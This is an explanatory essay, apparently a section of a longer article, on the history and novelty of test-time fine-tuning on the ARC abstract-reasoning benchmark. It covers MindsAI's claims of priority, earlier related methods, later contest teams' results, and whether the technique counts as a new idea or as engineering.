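Cole and Osman's paper lists written reasoning and examples in the prompt as lighter alternatives to full weight updates, and they never claimed to have ruled out other forms of adaptation. Full weight updates still made sense for the models they had. A LongT5 model is far smaller than The Duck's and had no training in long written reasoning, so changing its weights was probably the only practical way to make it learn much from a new puzzle.

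## Whether test-time fine-tuning on ARC was a new idea

Training a model further at test time is a decades-old idea. Cole and Osman claim only to have been the first to make it work on ARC, and the public record supports them. It is harder to say who devised the working recipe, because MindsAI published its version only after other teams had built their own.

### Earlier forms of the idea

In 1992 Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described local learning. For each new item, their system found the most similar examples in its training data, trained a model on those alone, and used that model to answer. TTFT also trains a model for a single question, but it makes the training data from the question itself.

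Language models already had a version of test-time fine-tuning called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts the next piece of text, then takes a training step on the actual text before predicting again. In *Dynamic Evaluation*, the writer Gwern traces the method to 2010 work by Mikolov and colleagues and gives "test-time finetuning" as another name for it. Ben Krause and colleagues developed it further in 2017.

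In the same year, Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network's starting weights so that the network can learn a new task from a handful of examples in a few optimiser steps.

The name "test-time training" comes from a 2019 paper by Yu Sun and colleagues on classifying images. Their system rotated each test image, trained the network to predict the rotation, and then classified the image with the updated network. This needed no outside label, since the applied rotation served as the label. Cole and Osman cite this paper and describe TTFT as a form of test-time training.

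ARC offers more to train on than a single unlabelled image does. In the first version of their paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) point out that each demonstration pair comes with its correct output.

MAML is probably the closest of these methods to TTFT, since both learn a new task from a few solved examples. But MAML trains on each example by itself, while TTFT keeps the other pairs in the model's input, so the model also practises working out a rule from examples. Akyürek and colleagues found that leaving out the other pairs made a real difference to the results.

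Cole and Osman also cite research on how MAML behaves on Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark for learning from a few images. In that research, the network relied mostly on features it had learned beforehand and adapted very little. ARC tasks have less in common with one another, so ARC was a better benchmark for finding out whether learning at test time could help much.

### The first use on ARC

Cole and Osman claim that they were the first to show that deep learning can work well on ARC. This is fair if "well" means competing with program search, since earlier neural networks had scored almost nothing. They also make the narrower claim that they were the first to succeed on ARC by running the optimiser during evaluation.

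Others in the field back the narrow claim. In their report on the 2024 contest, the organisers credit MindsAI with pioneering test-time training on ARC in 2023. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann of the ARChitects, who took first prize in that contest, write in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) that Cole first suggested the method for ARC and that Akyürek and colleagues later popularised it. They date Cole's suggestion to 2024, but in 2023 he and Osman had already written for Lab42 about their methods.

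Rivals have little reason to be generous about this, so their agreement carries some weight. But none of them could check the code, and they mostly relied on what the team said in public. Franzen and colleagues cite an interview with Cole on Lab42's website, and Akyürek and colleagues cite a podcast from June 2024. Someone else may also have tried the method earlier and failed, or kept quiet about it, so it is safer to say that MindsAI was the first to succeed with TTFT on ARC than that it was the first to think of it.

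Some outsiders recognised the older technique straight away. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a commenter linked to Cole's interview, identified the method as dynamic evaluation, and said the field had forgotten it "for some historical reason". Gwern's *‘dynamic evaluation (NN)’ directory* also includes a 2024 piece by Cole on ARC. The main idea was therefore public and recognisable well before Cole and Osman published their paper in 2025.

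### What later teams took from MindsAI

Cole and Osman call the work of Akyürek and colleagues a "replication" based on their own proposal. Akyürek and colleagues instead trace test-time training to Krause and Sun, and say of MindsAI only that it reported promising results with the method on ARC. They present their way of making practice puzzles and their voting method as new.

Both parts closely resemble what MindsAI says it was doing. But Akyürek and colleagues published in November 2024, about seven months before Cole and Osman, so they had no full description to replicate. They may have picked up some details from the podcast. More likely, they saw from MindsAI's scores that the approach was worth trying and worked out most of the method themselves.

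Cole and Osman also say that *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built on TTFT. Li and colleagues cite Sun for the technique, and they mention MindsAI partly to disagree with it. They trained the same Llama model in two ways on the same synthetic puzzles, once to predict the output grid and once to write a Python program. The two versions mostly solved different tasks, which they say contradicts MindsAI's case for direct prediction.

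Cole and Osman read the same study as strong validation of TTFT. Test-time training did help, raising the direct predictor's score from about 29% to 39% on the public evaluation set. But the program writer scored 38% without any test-time training, and the two together scored 54%, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for direct prediction.

The details of test-time training mattered a great deal. Akyürek and colleagues applied their own test-time methods to the direct predictor that Li and colleagues had trained, and raised its score from 39% to 53%. Their version used a separate adapter for each task, more kinds of transformation and a more elaborate vote. These changes added more than Li and colleagues had gained from test-time training.

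The ARChitects' results also show how much a team could add to the basic idea. Franzen and colleagues started with an 8-billion-weight model trained on ARC-like puzzles and added one part at a time, scoring each version on the public evaluation set:

| Version | Score |
|---|---:|
| Model after initial training | 18.3% |
| Test-time training added | 44.5% |
| 16 transformed copies of each task added | 62.5% |
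| Product-of-experts scoring added | 67.6% |
| Depth-first search added | 71.6% |

Test-time training accounts for 26 of the 53 points gained, and better ways of finding and choosing answers account for the rest. The split might look different if the parts had been added in another order.

Depth-first search builds an answer token by token and abandons it once its probability falls below a threshold, which was 9% in this test. Product-of-experts scoring then has the model rate each surviving answer in every transformed copy of the task, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose one grid gets 60% in one copy and 1% in another, while a second grid gets 30% in both. Averaging narrowly favours the first grid (30.5% to 30%), but multiplying strongly favours the second (0.09 to 0.006) because it penalises an answer that looks unlikely in any copy. With the full system, multiplying scored 71.6%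 and averaging 66.6%.

MindsAI's secrecy doesn't seem to have held these teams back much. The training settings missing from Cole and Osman's paper may not have been important secrets, since the ARChitects, who used 64 steps per task, found that changing their own settings made little difference.

The successors clearly did use open code from Hodel, a member of MindsAI. All three groups trained on data from his puzzle generator, RE-ARC, and Franzen and colleagues used no other ARC-like dataset for their model's initial training. Hodel's published work therefore probably helped the three groups more directly than the team's unpublished system did.

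By 2025 the method was standard among the leading contest teams. NVARC, the 2025 winner, got it by extending the ARChitects' 2024 system, so its link to MindsAI is indirect. The ARChitects switched to a diffusion model, which fills in a masked grid and can revise its own guesses, but they kept TTFT. According to Lambda (2025), the computing company that sponsored them, they trained a specialised model for each task over 128 steps. Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, combined test-time training with product-of-experts scoring and reached 21.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

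### New idea or engineering

The organisers and the MindsAI team agree that models with frozen weights did badly on ARC in 2024 and that test-time training helped a lot. The organisers took this as evidence that ordinary deep learning can't handle new tasks and that the field needs new ideas. Cole and Osman concluded nearly the opposite, as the title of their paper suggests. They see running the optimiser at test time as making full use of deep learning.

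Much of this disagreement is about what "deep learning" means. Chollet and colleagues later described test-time training as a kind of program refinement, in which the weights act as a program for one task and the optimiser improves it step by step. On that description, MindsAI was doing a form of the program search that Cole and Osman argue against. The disagreement still affects research choices, because someone who accepts the organisers' view would look for something to replace or supplement deep learning, while someone who accepts the team's would work on better training data and better use of the optimiser.

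There is a good case for calling MindsAI's achievement engineering. Test-time training, data augmentation and voting already existed. The team spent years producing synthetic puzzles for one benchmark, and it credits the last 19 points of its 2024 score to optimisations and longer training. Franzen and colleagues say their own winning method "builds on familiar techniques". Akyürek and colleagues added 14 points to another team's model, also by refining a known approach.

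The case that test-time fine-tuning on ARC was a new idea rests on the size of the effect and on the team's decision to count training as part of inference. Most developers would put the demonstration pairs in the prompt. MindsAI also trained the model on them, so that it learned from each task as part of answering it. In the team's own tests, this tripled a small model's score, to 39%. Much larger models with fixed weights had scored far lower. Akyürek and colleagues list Claude at 21% on the public evaluation set and one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models at 9%, both with examples in the prompt.

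The method looks like a skilful combination of known parts, but the result was new. Before 2023 there was no public evidence that such an old technique could perform so well on a test meant to expose the limits of deep learning.

The organisers have since moved closer to the engineering view. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to the accuracy target on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while closing the efficiency gap still required new science. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was then 24%, against a target of 85%. In December 2026 ARC Prize announced contest results in which four teams scored above 85% on the private set, which fits the judgement about accuracy. But these results don't show that TTFT was mere engineering in 2023, because a new idea can become routine once other teams have copied it.

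Li and colleagues had written that training direct predictors on more data was "unlikely to be fruitful", but NVARC won the 2025 contest by adding a lot of synthetic data to that kind of system. This favours Cole and Osman's advice to keep working with deep learning.

The organisers' point about efficiency is harder to answer. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI systems still reason well only in areas their training has covered, and that this now affects ARC scores too. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. TTFT depends on training in a similar way, since it worked best for MindsAI after long training on ARC-like puzzles.

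### The forecast for commercial systems

In their report on the 2024 contest, the organisers predicted that test-time training would become popular in production systems from 2026. Little public sign of this had appeared by December 2026. Commercial assistants adapt to their users mainly through long inputs and stored notes, and updating a model's weights in response to use is still largely a research topic.

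One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses old knowledge when it trains on something new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks where researchers first saw it more than 35 years ago. But forgetting is mainly a problem for a model that keeps its updates. Akyürek and colleagues avoid lasting damage by restoring the original weights after every task.

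The computing cost can also be small, at least for small models. The ARChitects' test-time training took an average of 51 seconds per task on a graphics card that they price at 36 cents an hour, or about half a cent per task. The training would cost far more for a leading commercial model, and the provider would have to manage separate weights for each request instead of serving everyone from one set.

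A bigger difficulty may be that most requests, unlike ARC tasks, don't come with solved examples. Reasoning models can adapt to a problem without such examples and without changing their weights, so providers have had less need for test-time training than the organisers expected. The forecast gave a starting year but no deadline, so it could still come true, though that year was probably too early.
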